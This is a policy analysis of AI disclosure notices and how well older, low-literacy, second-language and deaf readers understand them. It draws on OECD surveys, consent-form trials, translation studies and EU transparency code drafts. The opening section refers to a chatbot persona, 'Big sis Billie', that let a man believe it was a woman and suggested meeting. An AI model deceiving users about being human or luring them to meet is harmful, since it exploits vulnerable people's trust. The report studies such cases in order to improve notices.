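Repeated reminders help people who missed or forgot the first notice. The European Commission says they are probably necessary for chatbots that interact with older people, and New York's law requires them every three hours. Wongbandue's entire exchange with Billie was about 1,000 words, which two people could type in well under three hours, so a three-hour reminder might never have appeared.

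The reminder would be more useful at a risky moment, such as when a chatbot suggests meeting, gives an address or asks for money. However, a company that can detect such a moment could also stop its chatbot from doing these things, which would be the better remedy because a chatbot can't meet anyone and has no home.

A truthful answer to "Are you real?" has an advantage over all of these notices because it reaches people when they want to know and are already paying attention. They don't have to make out small print or remember the start of the chat, and the answer appears where they are reading. The wording still matters, because "I'm an AI" might have meant little to Linda Wongbandue. "No, I am a computer program, and there is nobody for you to visit" would be much harder to misunderstand.

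This remedy works only if people ask. Someone who never doubts that Billie is a woman gets no correction, so honest answers can't replace a visible notice. There is also no good evidence yet on how older adults respond to such answers, particularly after weeks of affectionate messages.

### Can reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human may be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that they cite several studies in which people knew their chatbot companions were not human and became strongly attached anyway. People may also confide in a chatbot because they expect a machine not to judge them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

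Reminders could also harm isolated people, who may feel even more alone on reading that the one companion they rely on is not a person. In the most extreme cases, the researchers warn, such reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Their concern is not specific to older people, but it applies to some who live alone. They base this prediction on research into relationships with chatbots, not on a trial of reminders.

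The best reply is that the argument concerns people who, in Laestadius's words, "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation", whereas Wongbandue did not know he was talking to one. A reminder gives someone in that position new information, and the disappointment of learning the truth early is much less serious than traveling to meet someone who does not exist.

The two kinds of user are hard to tell apart, however, and reminders timed to suit one may fail the other. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. But a person who has been deceived most needs to know they are talking to an AI when the conversation is emotional. A persistent label eases this conflict because both kinds of user can check it without being interrupted.

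The wording could also be gentler. Campos-Castillo notes in an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, that New York's reminders must also state that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". Saying that the companion is not human corrects the dangerous mistake of believing that it is. The statement about emotion adds little for someone who has made that mistake, and it is probably the more painful one for someone who has not. Campos-Castillo calls for research on the wording and timing of reminders. That research should include older adults with and without dementia.

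## Do AI notices work for people with low literacy?

About one adult in four across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has trouble with everyday texts. The estimate comes from the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 31% had low skills in reading or working with numbers, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* The share was 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* shows that 84% of these low-skilled adults, or about 26% of all adults, had low literacy. The figure would probably be higher if the survey included people over 65, because older adults tend to score lower.

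Most evidence on people with low literacy comes from skills tests, consent forms and privacy policies, so its lessons for AI notices are inferred.

### What low literacy means in practice

The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills has six reading levels, from "below Level 1" to Level 5, and the OECD counts adults at Level 1 or below as having low literacy. *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes a task from the lowest level, in which people read a very short text message from a bank and have to find out how long an identification code is valid. The message mentions only one length of time, so the answer is easy to find, but adults whose score matches the task's difficulty would still get it wrong about a third of the time.

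A task near the top of Level 1 asks people to find the number of bicycle bases in the city, using a short passage from a brochure about renting electric bicycles. The passage states the number directly but also contains several other numbers.

Even below Level 1 on the OECD's literacy scale, most people can tell whether a simple sentence makes sense. One sample sentence in the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* is "Two boys threw the wall." Most adults with low literacy can therefore read a short AI notice, in the narrow sense of understanding simple sentences.

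People with low literacy are more likely to struggle with what a notice leaves unstated, such as the need to check a chatbot's answer after reading "AI can make mistakes". The OECD describes people at Level 1 as able to find information that closely matches a question, and first mentions drawing conclusions from a text at Level 2. The notice "We use your chats unless you opt out" also contains a condition, which the OECD lists as a frequent feature of Level 4 tasks. Those tasks involve long texts, so a single "unless" is much easier, but a company can still avoid it.

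The OECD also timed adults with low skills as they judged whether sentences made sense. It classed readers as slow if they took at least 5.5 seconds per sentence, and as inaccurate if they made two or more mistakes. Combining speed and accuracy gave four types of reader, each about a quarter of the group. The last column of the table is an inference, because the OECD did not test notices.

| Type of reader | Speed and accuracy | Likely problem with a notice |
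|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Fast and accurate | Working out what to do about it |
| Effortful | Slow but accurate | Losing the notice before finishing it |
| Surface | Fast but inaccurate | Believing they have understood it |
| Struggling | Slow and inaccurate | Giving up or taking the wrong meaning |

The median time was 5.8 seconds per sentence, including the time to answer. The three-second pop-ups that AccessiWay warned about would disappear before many of these people had finished reading.

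### How people with low literacy read a page

People who read well usually scan a web page for the part they need. According to *Understanding Web Readers*, a university guide for web writers from SUNY Empire, readers with low literacy read word by word, take text literally and give up if there are too many words. They also stop at the first plausible answer, even if a better one comes later.

Eye-tracking recordings in ODPHP's *Reading and cognitive processing challenges online*, guidance from a US government health office, show some of these habits. In one, a user with limited literacy reads and re-reads every word of a page. In another, a user reads only the bulleted lists and skips the dense paragraphs. Individual recordings cannot show how common each habit is, but they are a good reason to keep a notice short and separate from other text.

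Readers who stop early can also take a notice to mean the opposite of what it says. Suppose a data-use notice begins "Your privacy matters to us" and doesn't mention until the fourth sentence that the company trains AI on people's chats. Someone who stops after the first sentence may conclude that the company keeps chats private. The company could prevent this critical confusion by opening with the sentence about training.

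### Rewriting two notices

The notice in Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with "Big sis Billie" was "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." It is only 11 words long, but "generated", "inaccurate" and "inappropriate" are hard words. A slow reader who recognizes "accurate" and "appropriate" but misses the "in" will mistake the warning for a recommendation.

A plainer version might read, "This is a computer program called AI. It is not a person. It can tell you things that are wrong. It can also send rude or sexual messages."

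This version is more than twice as long, so it takes up more of a phone screen. It also leaves out dangerous advice, which "inappropriate" could cover along with rude or sexual messages. A company may be unwilling to put the word "sexual" above a chat window, which is one reason notices still use vague words like "inappropriate".

The data-use notice "We may use your chats to train our models" contains only short, common words, but "train" and "models" have unfamiliar meanings here.

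| Original | How someone might misread it | Plainer wording | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" | It probably won't happen to me | "We use" | The company has to commit itself |
| "chats" | Conversations with friends | "what you write here" | Leaves out photos and voice recordings |
| "train" | Teach staff | "teach" | Still unclear how a program learns |
| "models" | People who model clothes | "our computer program" | The company may train several programs |

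A notice for people with low literacy might read, "We keep what you write here. We use it to teach our computer program how to answer other people." Two buttons could follow, "Yes, use my messages" and "No, do not use my messages". The notice would then not need the word "unless", and the buttons would make sense to someone who reads nothing else.

The word "may" is the hardest to replace, because only the company knows what it does with people's chats. A rewriter who guesses can make a vague notice false. For example, "Nobody reads your messages" is much easier to understand than a paragraph about human reviewers, but it is wrong if employees check a sample of chats.

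These versions are illustrations, and only a test with readers could show whether they work.

### Does plain wording help?

The best recent test that measured reading skill had encouraging results but serious flaws. In *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024) rewrote four sections of a consent form for a cancer drug trial, using shorter sentences and more common words. This lowered the text from grade 12 to grade 8 on a readability formula. In an online survey, 192 adults in the US state of Georgia read the original and answered 15 true-or-false questions. They then took a vocabulary test, as a measure of reading skill, and a working memory test. After that, they read the simplified version and answered the questions again.

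The average score rose from 9.15 to 10.53 with the simplified version. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 7.5, so people learned less from either version than the raw scores suggest. About 53% of participants did better with the simplified version, a third got the same score and 15% did worse.

People with weaker vocabulary or working memory scored lower on both the original and simplified versions, but simplification helped them about as much as it helped everyone else. This suggests a company could write one plain notice for all its users instead of a special version for people with low literacy, who may not want to pick the "easy" one. However, the gap between strong and weak readers would stay about as wide as before.

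The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Everyone read the original first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions a second time, as Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge. The published scores for the four sections of the simplified form also add up to 9.69, not the published total of 10.53. If 9.69 is correct, the gain is about half a point instead of 1.4. Participants also had to read long texts in an online survey, which probably excluded many people at the lowest reading levels.

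The simplified form also left things out. The original section on the study's purpose mentions a tumor biopsy, two scans and a blood sample. The simplified section is about half as long and mentions none of them. Two cancer doctors judged the new text accurate and complete. The full consent form may describe these procedures elsewhere, but the example shows a weakness of expert review. Doctors know that a trial like this involves a biopsy, so they may not notice that the section doesn't tell patients about it.

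There is some evidence on messages about AI itself, but not for people with low literacy. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page card that explains an AI system's risks and benefits. They gave 235 people either the card or a full report and asked them to write an email for or against using the system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The participants included members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race, but not by literacy. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research in which people with weak number skills understood risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". This is relevant to notices that give an error rate, because most adults with low literacy also have trouble with numbers.

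Easy Read goes further than plain language, using very short sentences, usually with a picture beside each one. Its main audience is people with intellectual disabilities. Public bodies and charities use it widely, but a 2016 review by Rebekah Sutherland and Tom Isherwood found mixed evidence that it improves understanding. The review covered people with intellectual disabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about people who read poorly for other reasons, such as little schooling.

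One possible reason for the mixed results is that very short sentences can leave out the words that connect ideas. "The AI can be wrong. Ask a doctor." leaves readers to work out how the two sentences are related. "Ask a doctor, because the AI can be wrong" gives the reason, though its length would make it score as harder on a readability formula.

### Icons and alarming pictures

Replacing text with icons may not help people with low literacy, because they may interpret an icon differently from how its designers intended. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (Pervez, Rahat and colleagues, 2026) claims that people with low literacy often take a lock icon, which is supposed to mean "secure", to mean "access denied". The paper gives no source for this example and did not test it, so it is plausible but unproven. The EU's icons use the letters "AI", so they won't help someone who cannot read those letters.

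Pervez and colleagues interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, who had difficulty reading text on their phones. Only two could read and explain a finance app's privacy policy. The policy was in English, which most of the workers struggled with, so the result reflects language as well as literacy. Twenty-five of the 34 regularly used WhatsApp, where Meta offers its AI assistant, so people who cannot read a privacy policy may well come across a chatbot.

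Eight of the workers relied on relatives or shopkeepers to install apps for them. One said a nephew had installed an app. If a notice appears only at sign-up, the nephew would see it instead of the person who uses the app every day. This is another reason to show notices during use.

The researchers then tried two alternatives to written policies. They used a language model to summarize apps' privacy policies, translated the summaries into Urdu and converted them to speech. They also used AI to create pictures of worst-case scenarios. For example, the picture for location access showed a stranger tracking someone's home.

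At first, 88% of the men and 73% of the women felt confident about installing a finance app. After the spoken summary, 86% of the men and 42% of the women were cautious, and after the pictures, 94% of the men and 92% of the women were. Both groups clearly became more cautious, but the exact figures are doubtful because the men's initial ratings add up to more than 100%, and 73% of the ten women who took part is not a whole number of people.

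A bigger problem is that Pervez and colleagues measured how cautious people became but did not test what they understood afterward. A picture of a stalker would make most people wary of any app that uses their location, including a trustworthy map app. The researchers acknowledge that such images could put people off legitimate financial services. Similarly, a frightening picture next to a chatbot might make people distrust all its answers without helping them see which ones to check.

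### Video instead of text

Video avoids the need to read, but recent trials have not shown that people understand it better than text. In *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent*, Afolabi, Cheung and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 435 people aged 13 to 24 to a 90-second video or a written form about a study of a program for quitting vaping. The video group averaged 8.84 correct answers out of 11 and the written group 8.62, not a significant difference. Each group did better on some questions.

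| What participants had to recognize | Video | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small risk to privacy | 59% | 50% |
| Some questions may feel uncomfortable | 71% | 62% |
| There is no daily survey | 84% | 91% |
| Surveys take place now and after 1, 4 and 7 months | 83% | 90% |

The video was better for risks and the written form for the schedule, but the differences were small and some could be due to chance. If the pattern holds for AI notices, speech or video would suit a warning that a chatbot can be wrong, and text would suit details such as how long a company keeps chats.

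The trial also cannot show whether video helps people with low literacy. All participants had to be able to read English, and 85% reported rarely or never needing help with written health information, so most had less to gain from a video than people who struggle to read.

Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025), in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, cite earlier studies in which video may have helped people with little education or low literacy most. Their trial did not focus on this group. They randomly assigned 175 patients and caregivers at a children's hospital in Toronto to learn about a patient registry from either a video of almost seven minutes or a written form. The median score was 11 out of 12 for the video and 10 for the form, with no real difference between the groups. Participants strongly preferred the video.

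Participants in both groups got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% correctly answered whether they were eligible for the registry, which is worse than guessing. Most participants were not eligible, so many had apparently understood the facts but drawn the wrong conclusion about themselves. Someone reading a chatbot warning could easily do the same, correctly repeating that "AI can make mistakes" while still assuming that the answer about their own tablets is right.

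### Can language models simplify notices?

Language models can simplify a text in seconds, and some evidence suggests that this helps readers. In a randomized study from 2025, Theo Guidroz and colleagues at Google had 4,563 people read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model, then answer multiple-choice questions. People who read the simplified texts scored about 4 percentage points higher. The gain was almost 15 points for medical research articles but only 3.5 points for legal texts, which are the most similar to data-use notices. This is better evidence than a readability score because the researchers tested what people understood, but the results are averages for all participants, not for people with low literacy.

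The model's summaries also have to be accurate. In the Lahore study, two lawyers checked ten of them and found no invented data practices, but two summaries needed edits to clarify how the app shared data, which is probably what users most need to know. With a sample this small, up to about a quarter of all the summaries could still plausibly contain an invented practice. The paper does not specify whether the lawyers checked the Urdu version that the workers heard.

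Rodgers, Microsoft's director of disability policy, argues in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material* that AI can greatly expand access to information for disabled people. The Easy Read version published with the article, which Rodgers made using AI, is a good example of how content can change. It explains some difficult terms well, for instance defining "means-tested" as "a rule that checks your money to see if you qualify".

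The Easy Read version leaves out the full article's point that some organizations oppose any use of generative AI for accessible communication. It also turns an EU requirement for understandable product instructions and documentation into a much broader law that "information must be easy to read, understand, and use". People who rely on Easy Read get a more positive picture of both AI and their legal rights. Rodgers calls human review "nonnegotiable", but either nobody noticed these changes or nobody considered them important.

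Rodgers also suggests that people ask an AI assistant to explain words they don't know. This could help people who want to ask privately, and a voice assistant would spare them the typing. But people can only ask about something if they realize they haven't understood it, and fast but inaccurate readers may often not realize this. The assistant could also be wrong about what its own company does with their data.

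Language models are most useful for rewriting documents when there are too many for people to rewrite, such as the privacy policies of 50 loan apps. An AI notice is usually one or two sentences that a company shows to thousands or millions of people. The company can afford to have a person write it, have a lawyer check that it is still true, and ask people with low literacy to explain it in their own words before releasing it.

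## Do AI notices work for people reading in a second language?

Many non-native readers read very well in another language. A Brazilian engineer who moves to Ireland may follow technical manuals in English and still not know what "opt out" means. Translating the notice into Portuguese would solve most of the engineer's problem. It would help a Portuguese speaker with low literacy much less, because they may struggle with the Portuguese too. Such readers need plain wording as well as the right language.

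No published study appears to have tested how well non-native readers understand AI notices, so most of what follows is inferred from research on language learning, medical consent and translated instructions.

### Why short notices are hard

Researchers who study language learning measure vocabulary coverage, the share of words in a text that the reader knows. Hu and Nation (2000) replaced words in a story with nonsense words and estimated that learners need to know about 98% of the words to follow a text without help. Schmitt and colleagues (2011) tested 661 learners and found that understanding rose steadily with the share of words they knew, with no sharp threshold.

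A reader who knows 98% of the words in a text meets one unknown word in 50. YouTube's label "Altered or synthetic content" has four words, so a reader who doesn't know "synthetic" knows 75% of them. Unlike a story, the label has no other sentences to help the reader guess the word.

Reading in a second language is slower even for people who do it well. Cop and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of Dutch-speaking students as they read half a novel in Dutch and half in English. The students, who were young, well educated and under no time pressure, took about 20% longer per sentence in English. In its advice on its AI icons, reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the European Commission recommends keeping a temporary label on screen long enough for people with "cognitive or processing difficulties". The advice does not mention non-native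 readers, but they would benefit from the same extra time.

False friends are words that resemble words in another language but mean something else. They are especially risky because readers who think they know a word have no reason to look it up. Phrasal verbs such as "make up" are hard to understand even though each word is easy. The table gives invented examples.

| Notice | How a reader might misunderstand it | Clearer wording |
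|---|---|---|
| "We will eventually delete your data" | "We might delete your data", because German "eventuell" means "possibly" | "We will delete your data after 30 days" |
| "We may use your chats" | "We may use your cats", because that is what "chats" means in French | "We use what you write here" |
| "AI can make things up" | "AI can build things" | "AI can invent facts" |
| "This answer may not be accurate" | "This answer is not allowed to be accurate" | "This answer could be wrong" |

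French speakers also use "chat" for online conversations, so few would confuse it with their word for "cat". But a German speaker could easily read "eventually" as "possibly", the meaning of the German "eventuell", and think that something promised only might happen.

Wording that suits people with low literacy does not always suit non-native readers. "Make things up" uses short, common words and would score well on a readability formula, but the less common "invent" may be easier for speakers of French, Spanish and Italian because it resembles words in their languages. "Generated" is hard for many native speakers with little schooling, but a Spanish speaker will recognize it from "generado". A company that writes one notice for everyone should therefore test it with both groups.

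### What "may" means

A learner who skips the word "may" in a limits notice such as "AI may make mistakes" still gets roughly the right message, that AI makes mistakes. The word matters more in a data-use notice, where it can mean either permission or possibility.

German has "dürfen" for permission and "können" for ability or possibility, so a translator often has to choose between them. The German version will then commit the company to one meaning more clearly than the English does. The translator can't know which meaning the company intends without asking. If nobody asks, German and English users may agree to different things.

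### Whose abbreviation?

The abbreviation for artificial intelligence is "KI" in German and "IA" in French, Spanish and Italian. The people drafting the EU's Code of Practice on AI labels changed their approach to these differences twice in six months.

The first draft of the EU's code on AI transparency, which the European Commission published in December 2025, proposed a two-letter icon that could follow national languages, such as "AI", "KI" or "IA". Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), the independent experts who led the drafting, dropped this option in their *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final Code, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, keeps the English letters but adds an exception.

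| Version | Letters in the icon | Words describing AI's role | Spoken notice on audio deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | English or national abbreviation | "Fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" | Plain language, with no particular language required |
| March 2026 | "AI" only | For example, "Made by AI" or "Manipulated with AI" | Same language as the content, where applicable |
| June 2026 | "AI", unless national language law rules out English | "Generated" or "modified", both optional | Same language as the content, or English |

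The exception covers national laws on the use of languages in commercial or administrative matters. A well-known example is France's Toubon law of 1994, which requires French in advertising and product information. French lawyers would need to determine whether it prohibits the English abbreviation "AI" on a video, and the Code only permits the national abbreviation in such cases.

There is a good argument for using the same letters in AI labels everywhere. Otherwise, a Romanian who works in Spain and then in Germany has to learn that "IA" and "KI" mean the same thing, and a video shared across borders carries a foreign label. Many people also know the English abbreviation from product names and the news. But "AI" would be harder to understand for people who know only their own language's abbreviation, probably including many older people.

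The rule on spoken notices is harder to defend. Under the final Code, a company could put an English disclaimer at the start of a Bulgarian-language radio clip with a faked voice. Someone who speaks only Bulgarian would understand the clip but not the warning. The second draft would have prevented this. A regulator could still object, because signatories must consider the audience's language proficiency, but the Code explicitly allows English.

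The words beside the letters raise the same problem. The page that Certifico reproduces lists the Commission's icons in black, white and two semi-transparent versions, but lists none in other languages. Publishers can add their own words, but putting a phrase such as "voices generated with" before the icon does not work in every language. Hungarian expresses "with" as an ending on the noun, so a Hungarian publisher would need a different construction.

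Luxembourg's administrative languages are Luxembourgish, French and German, and almost half of its residents are foreign citizens. ALIA, the media regulator that a Luxembourg bill would put in charge of AI labels, presents them in English as "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED" in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated or Modified Content*. Labels with words did better in the Commission's user tests, but if the participants read English well, that result would not carry over to a Luxembourg resident who reads only French or Portuguese.

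The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, and could use these reviews to add tested versions in other languages.

### Words that change meaning across borders

A study by Epstein and colleagues, with participants in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, found that people most consistently connect "AI-generated" with content made using AI. This makes the term a better starting point for an international label than one tested only on Americans. But comparing countries doesn't show whether people understand the term in a second language. A Mexican who recognizes it in Spanish may not recognize it in English or German.

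Other terms become ambiguous in translation. In Italian, "sintetico" means both "synthetic" and "concise". The Italian text of Article 50, which Certifico reprints, refers to "contenuti [...] testuali sintetici", and a reader who doesn't know the subject could think this means short texts. An Italian version of YouTube's label would have the same problem if it translated "synthetic" as "sintetico".

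The Italian law also leaves "deep fake" in English, so readers have to know a foreign term or look up the definition. The EU's icons avoid that term, as well as "manipulated", which appeared in the second draft's sample labels. "Manipulated" suggests dishonesty in English, and its Italian equivalent can too, whereas "modified" describes a change without implying a motive.

In Chinese, "rengong" is the "artificial" in the term for artificial intelligence, but on customer service lines it means a human agent. If an interaction notice shortened the term to "rengong", readers would think they were dealing with a person.

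### When the chatbot speaks more languages than its notices

A chatbot usually replies in the language the user writes in, but the AI notice below the chat appears in the language of the app's menus. If the app has no Tigrinya version, someone who writes in Tigrinya may get fluent answers above a notice in English. The fluent answers could make the problem worse, because they give the user little reason to think that anything important is in another language.

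The European Commission recommends combining a greeting in the chat with a label that stays on screen. The greeting could help second-language readers if the chatbot repeated it in their language after the first message. When someone asks a chatbot whether it is AI, it must answer, and it can do so in the language of the question without a separate translation. Providers would still have to check that the answer is as clear in Tigrinya as in English.

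Some AI tools listen to a conversation without taking part in it, such as those many doctors use to write up consultations. The Commission lists transcription tools among the systems that do not interact directly with people, so a clinic would probably not need an interaction notice for a tool that only takes notes. What the patient understands then depends on data protection law, medical rules and how the doctor asks for permission.

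Research on medical consent suggests that AI notices may work less well for people reading in a second language. At a hospital with on-site interpreters, Schenker and colleagues (2007) found complete records of informed consent for 53% of English-speaking patients and 28% of patients with limited English. The study examined paperwork, so it does not show how many patients understood the procedure. In a telephone survey of 1,200 Californians in 11 languages, Wilson and colleagues (2005) found that people with limited English were more likely to report trouble understanding a medical situation or a medicine label. Patients can easily say yes to a quick spoken question about an AI note-taker without understanding it, especially if they don't want to delay the doctor.

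### Who has to translate?

India has one of the broadest translation requirements. Under its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, companies must let people read both the privacy notice and the consent request in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule to the constitution. According to the timetable the government published in November 2025, this duty takes effect in May 2027. People have to find the language option to use it, so a menu that lists Tamil in Tamil script is more useful than one that lists it in English.

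California's privacy regulations tie the language of a notice to the languages a business normally uses with consumers. This rule is easy to apply, but a company that deals with customers only in English never has to translate its notices. Under section 1632 of California's Civil Code, by contrast, businesses that negotiate certain contracts, such as some loans and leases, mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean must provide a translation before the customer signs. A similar rule for AI notices would suit chatbots well, because the provider's software can already identify the language the user is writing in.

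Under the EU data protection authorities' transparency guidelines, organizations that target people who speak other languages should give them an accurate, understandable translation of privacy information. The Dutch authority fined TikTok €750,000 in 2021 because its privacy statement for Dutch users, many of them young children, was only in English.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are less specific. A footnote calls for notices in the official language or languages of the country where the service is offered, but only where children are part of the target audience. For everyone else, a notice must meet the general standard of being easy to understand. An English notice on a Polish-language chatbot would probably not meet that standard. But a notice in an official language does not help a newly arrived refugee who cannot read it, and the footnote would not require a notice in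 Ukrainian or Arabic even for children.

### Translation errors

Translating a notice does not guarantee that people can use it. Sharif and Tse (2010) studied Spanish medicine labels from Bronx pharmacies, most of which used computer programs to translate. Half of the 76 labels had errors, and 32 mixed English with Spanish. One of the phrases left in English was "once a day", which is confusing because "once" means eleven in Spanish.

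Taira and colleagues (2021) had speakers of the target languages check 400 Google Translate versions of hospital discharge instructions. The translations kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of cases, ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. In one Armenian version, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. Today's language models translate much better, so these figures probably overstate current error rates. Translations into languages with little text online are still likely to be the least accurate, and speakers of those languages are often the least able to read the English version instead.

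Professionals who apply AI labels also rely on machine translation. Freelens, a German photographers' association, published *Leitfaden zu den KI-Kennzeichnungspflichten der EU* (Schwelle and Urban, 2026), a guide to the labeling rules. Schwelle and Urban note that they translated the English originals with help from Anthropic's Claude. The guide came out three days before the rules took effect, and readers might otherwise have had nothing in German in time. However, a mistake in the guide could affect many photographers' labels, so a person needs to check the translation.

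A 2024 US federal regulation requires health care providers that receive federal funding to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. This requirement would probably apply to a consent form for an AI note-taker. The Commission's guidelines create a weaker incentive for human review, because their labeling exception for articles that a person has reviewed also covers AI translations.

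Checking that a translation is accurate doesn't show that readers will understand it. A common check is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into the original language. "Contenuto sintetico" would come back as "synthetic content" and pass, even if Italian readers thought it meant a summary. A company that tests only its English notice will miss this misunderstanding. It needs to ask a few readers of each language, including second-language readers, what the notice means.

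## Do AI notices work for deaf people?

Sign languages have no everyday written form, so a signed AI notice needs a video or a live signer. Most companies offer text instead and assume that people who can't hear can read it. Most people with hearing loss can, but many Deaf signers find written text difficult.

No published study appears to have tested an AI notice in sign language. The evidence comes from research on health information, consent forms and sign language technology, so any conclusions about AI notices are inferences.

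About 48 million people in the United States are deaf or hard of hearing, according to *Availability and Readability of Emergency Preparedness Materials*. Only about 500,000 are Deaf signers, according to *Predictors of health literacy among Deaf American Sign Language users* (McKee, Plegue and colleagues, 2025). Most of the others lost some hearing as adults, long after they learned to read, and never learned to sign. The table shows which notices are likely to reach which people.

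| Person | Spoken notice | Text or captions | Signed video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost hearing later in life and doesn't sign | Catches part of it or none | Usually enough | No use |
| Deaf since childhood and fluent in writing | Usually misses it | Enough | Useful only if they sign |
| Deaf signer who finds written text hard | Misses it | May see it without understanding it | Best chance |

### Spoken notices

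The European Commission expects an AI phone agent to say at the start of a call that it is AI. An agent that books appointments or negotiates for someone must also disclose whom it is acting for. How much of this information a deaf person receives depends on how they use the phone.

Some people read live, software-generated captions of the other party's speech. The notice comes in the first few seconds, when the captions may still be starting or lagging. Others use a text relay service, in which an operator types what the other party says. US rules require operators to relay the conversation word for word unless the caller asks for a summary. A summary could easily shorten "This is an AI-powered assistant" to "assistant", which the Commission considers too vague. Operators must also tell callers when they reach a recording or an automated menu, but an AI agent that talks like a person may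 not sound like either.

In a video relay call, a human interpreter signs what the other party says. Interpreters normally sign in the first person, so when an AI agent says "I am an AI assistant", the caller sees a person sign those words. Experienced callers know that "I" doesn't refer to the interpreter, but the interpreter's face and rhythm can still make the agent seem human. A notice such as "The company's computer is speaking" would be harder to misunderstand.

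Deaf callers also lose a clue that helps hearing callers who miss the notice recognise AI. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists a robotic voice among the things that can make the use of AI obvious. Captions and interpretation remove that clue.

The Commission's advice on phone notices covers spoken statements, reminders and tones, but not captions, text messages or interpreters. Its recommendation to combine text, sound and images is only best practice and depends on the context and the provider's resources. A small company whose AI agent phones customers therefore has no clear instruction to text them as well, unless accessibility law applies, as it does to banking.

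The voluntary EU Code of Practice is stricter, because it requires audio deepfakes to carry a visual notice as well as a spoken one wherever there is a screen. According to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, this includes smartphones and car dashboards, and live or long recordings also need reminders. The Code doesn't cover phone agents, so a company that signs it must show an icon when it publishes a faked voice in a podcast app, but not when its AI agent calls the same phone.

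Deaf people may read a podcast's transcript without opening the player where the AI icon appears. Transcription software will usually include the spoken disclaimer, but an editor may cut it along with the greetings and advertisements. Publishers could avoid this by putting the disclaimer on the transcript's first line.

*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) explains that, for video, the Code makes icons or labels the main method of disclosure and sound an additional one. This suits deaf viewers, but a label such as "AI modified" doesn't tell them whether AI changed the picture or the voice. Captions look the same for a cloned voice as for a real one. Captioners already mark music and laughter in brackets, and they could mark an AI-generated voice the same way.

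Voice assistants on speakers without a screen cannot display a notice. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) compares voice-based ways of using an assistant with a touch interface that runs on a language model. Someone who uses an assistant by touch may never hear its spoken introduction, so the notice has to appear on the screen.

### Why writing it down isn't always enough

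Sign languages have their own grammar and are not visual versions of the spoken languages around them. Many signers learn to sign late. *A qualitative exploration of trial-related terminology* (Young, Oram et al., 2016) reports that fewer than 5% of deaf children have a Deaf parent, and that 87% of deaf children in England use only spoken language at school. Many deaf children therefore have to learn to read a language they can't hear, without a fluent first language to build on.

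Deaf signers differ from most non-native readers because they have no other written language to switch to. A Brazilian engineer who stumbles over "opt out" can read a Portuguese version of the notice instead.

Deaf signers also miss much of what hearing people learn by chance. *Deaf Adults' Health Literacy and Access to Health Information* reports that lipreading conveys less than 30% of what people say. It also describes "dinner table syndrome", in which deaf people spend years watching relatives hold conversations they can't follow. Deaf signers are therefore less likely to have learned that chatbots invent facts, which a hearing person may pick up from the radio or a colleague, so the notice may have to explain more.

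Reading skill varies widely among deaf people. McKee and colleagues tested 408 Deaf signers and 445 hearing people in Chicago, Flint and Rochester. The Deaf participants read English at an average grade level of 7.7, and the hearing participants at 9.4. But scores varied so much within each group that, if they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Deaf participant would outscore a randomly chosen hearing one more than a third of the time. The test asked people to separate printed words that ran together, so it measured word recognition and speed, not whether they could understand sentences.

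Simple text can work even for people with limited reading skills. In *Improving Knowledge About Pregnancy for Deaf South African Women of Reproductive Age*, Haricharan, Hacking and colleagues (2023) sent signing Deaf women 66 simplified text messages over 22 weeks. The women knew significantly more about pregnancy afterward, although some found the medical terms hard. A similar campaign for hearing women had produced no significant gain. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. It also spread the information over months, while users see an AI notice for only a few seconds.

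### What health literacy can show

The best-known studies measuring how well Deaf signers understand information are about health. In *Assessing Health Literacy in Deaf American Sign Language Users* (2015), Michael McKee and colleagues adapted a health literacy test into American Sign Language (ASL) and gave it to 166 Deaf people, while 239 hearing people took it in English. The test has six questions about a nutrition label. Among the Deaf participants, 48% had inadequate health literacy. Deaf participants were 6.9 times more likely than hearing participants to score that low.

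The 2025 study repeated the test with more people in more places and found a smaller gap. The odds of inadequate health literacy were 3.7 times as high for Deaf participants as for hearing participants, but the share who had it was less than 3.7 times as high. If 20% of hearing people had inadequate health literacy (an invented figure), their odds would be 20 to 80. Odds 3.7 times as high would mean about 48% of Deaf people had it, 2.4 times the hearing rate.

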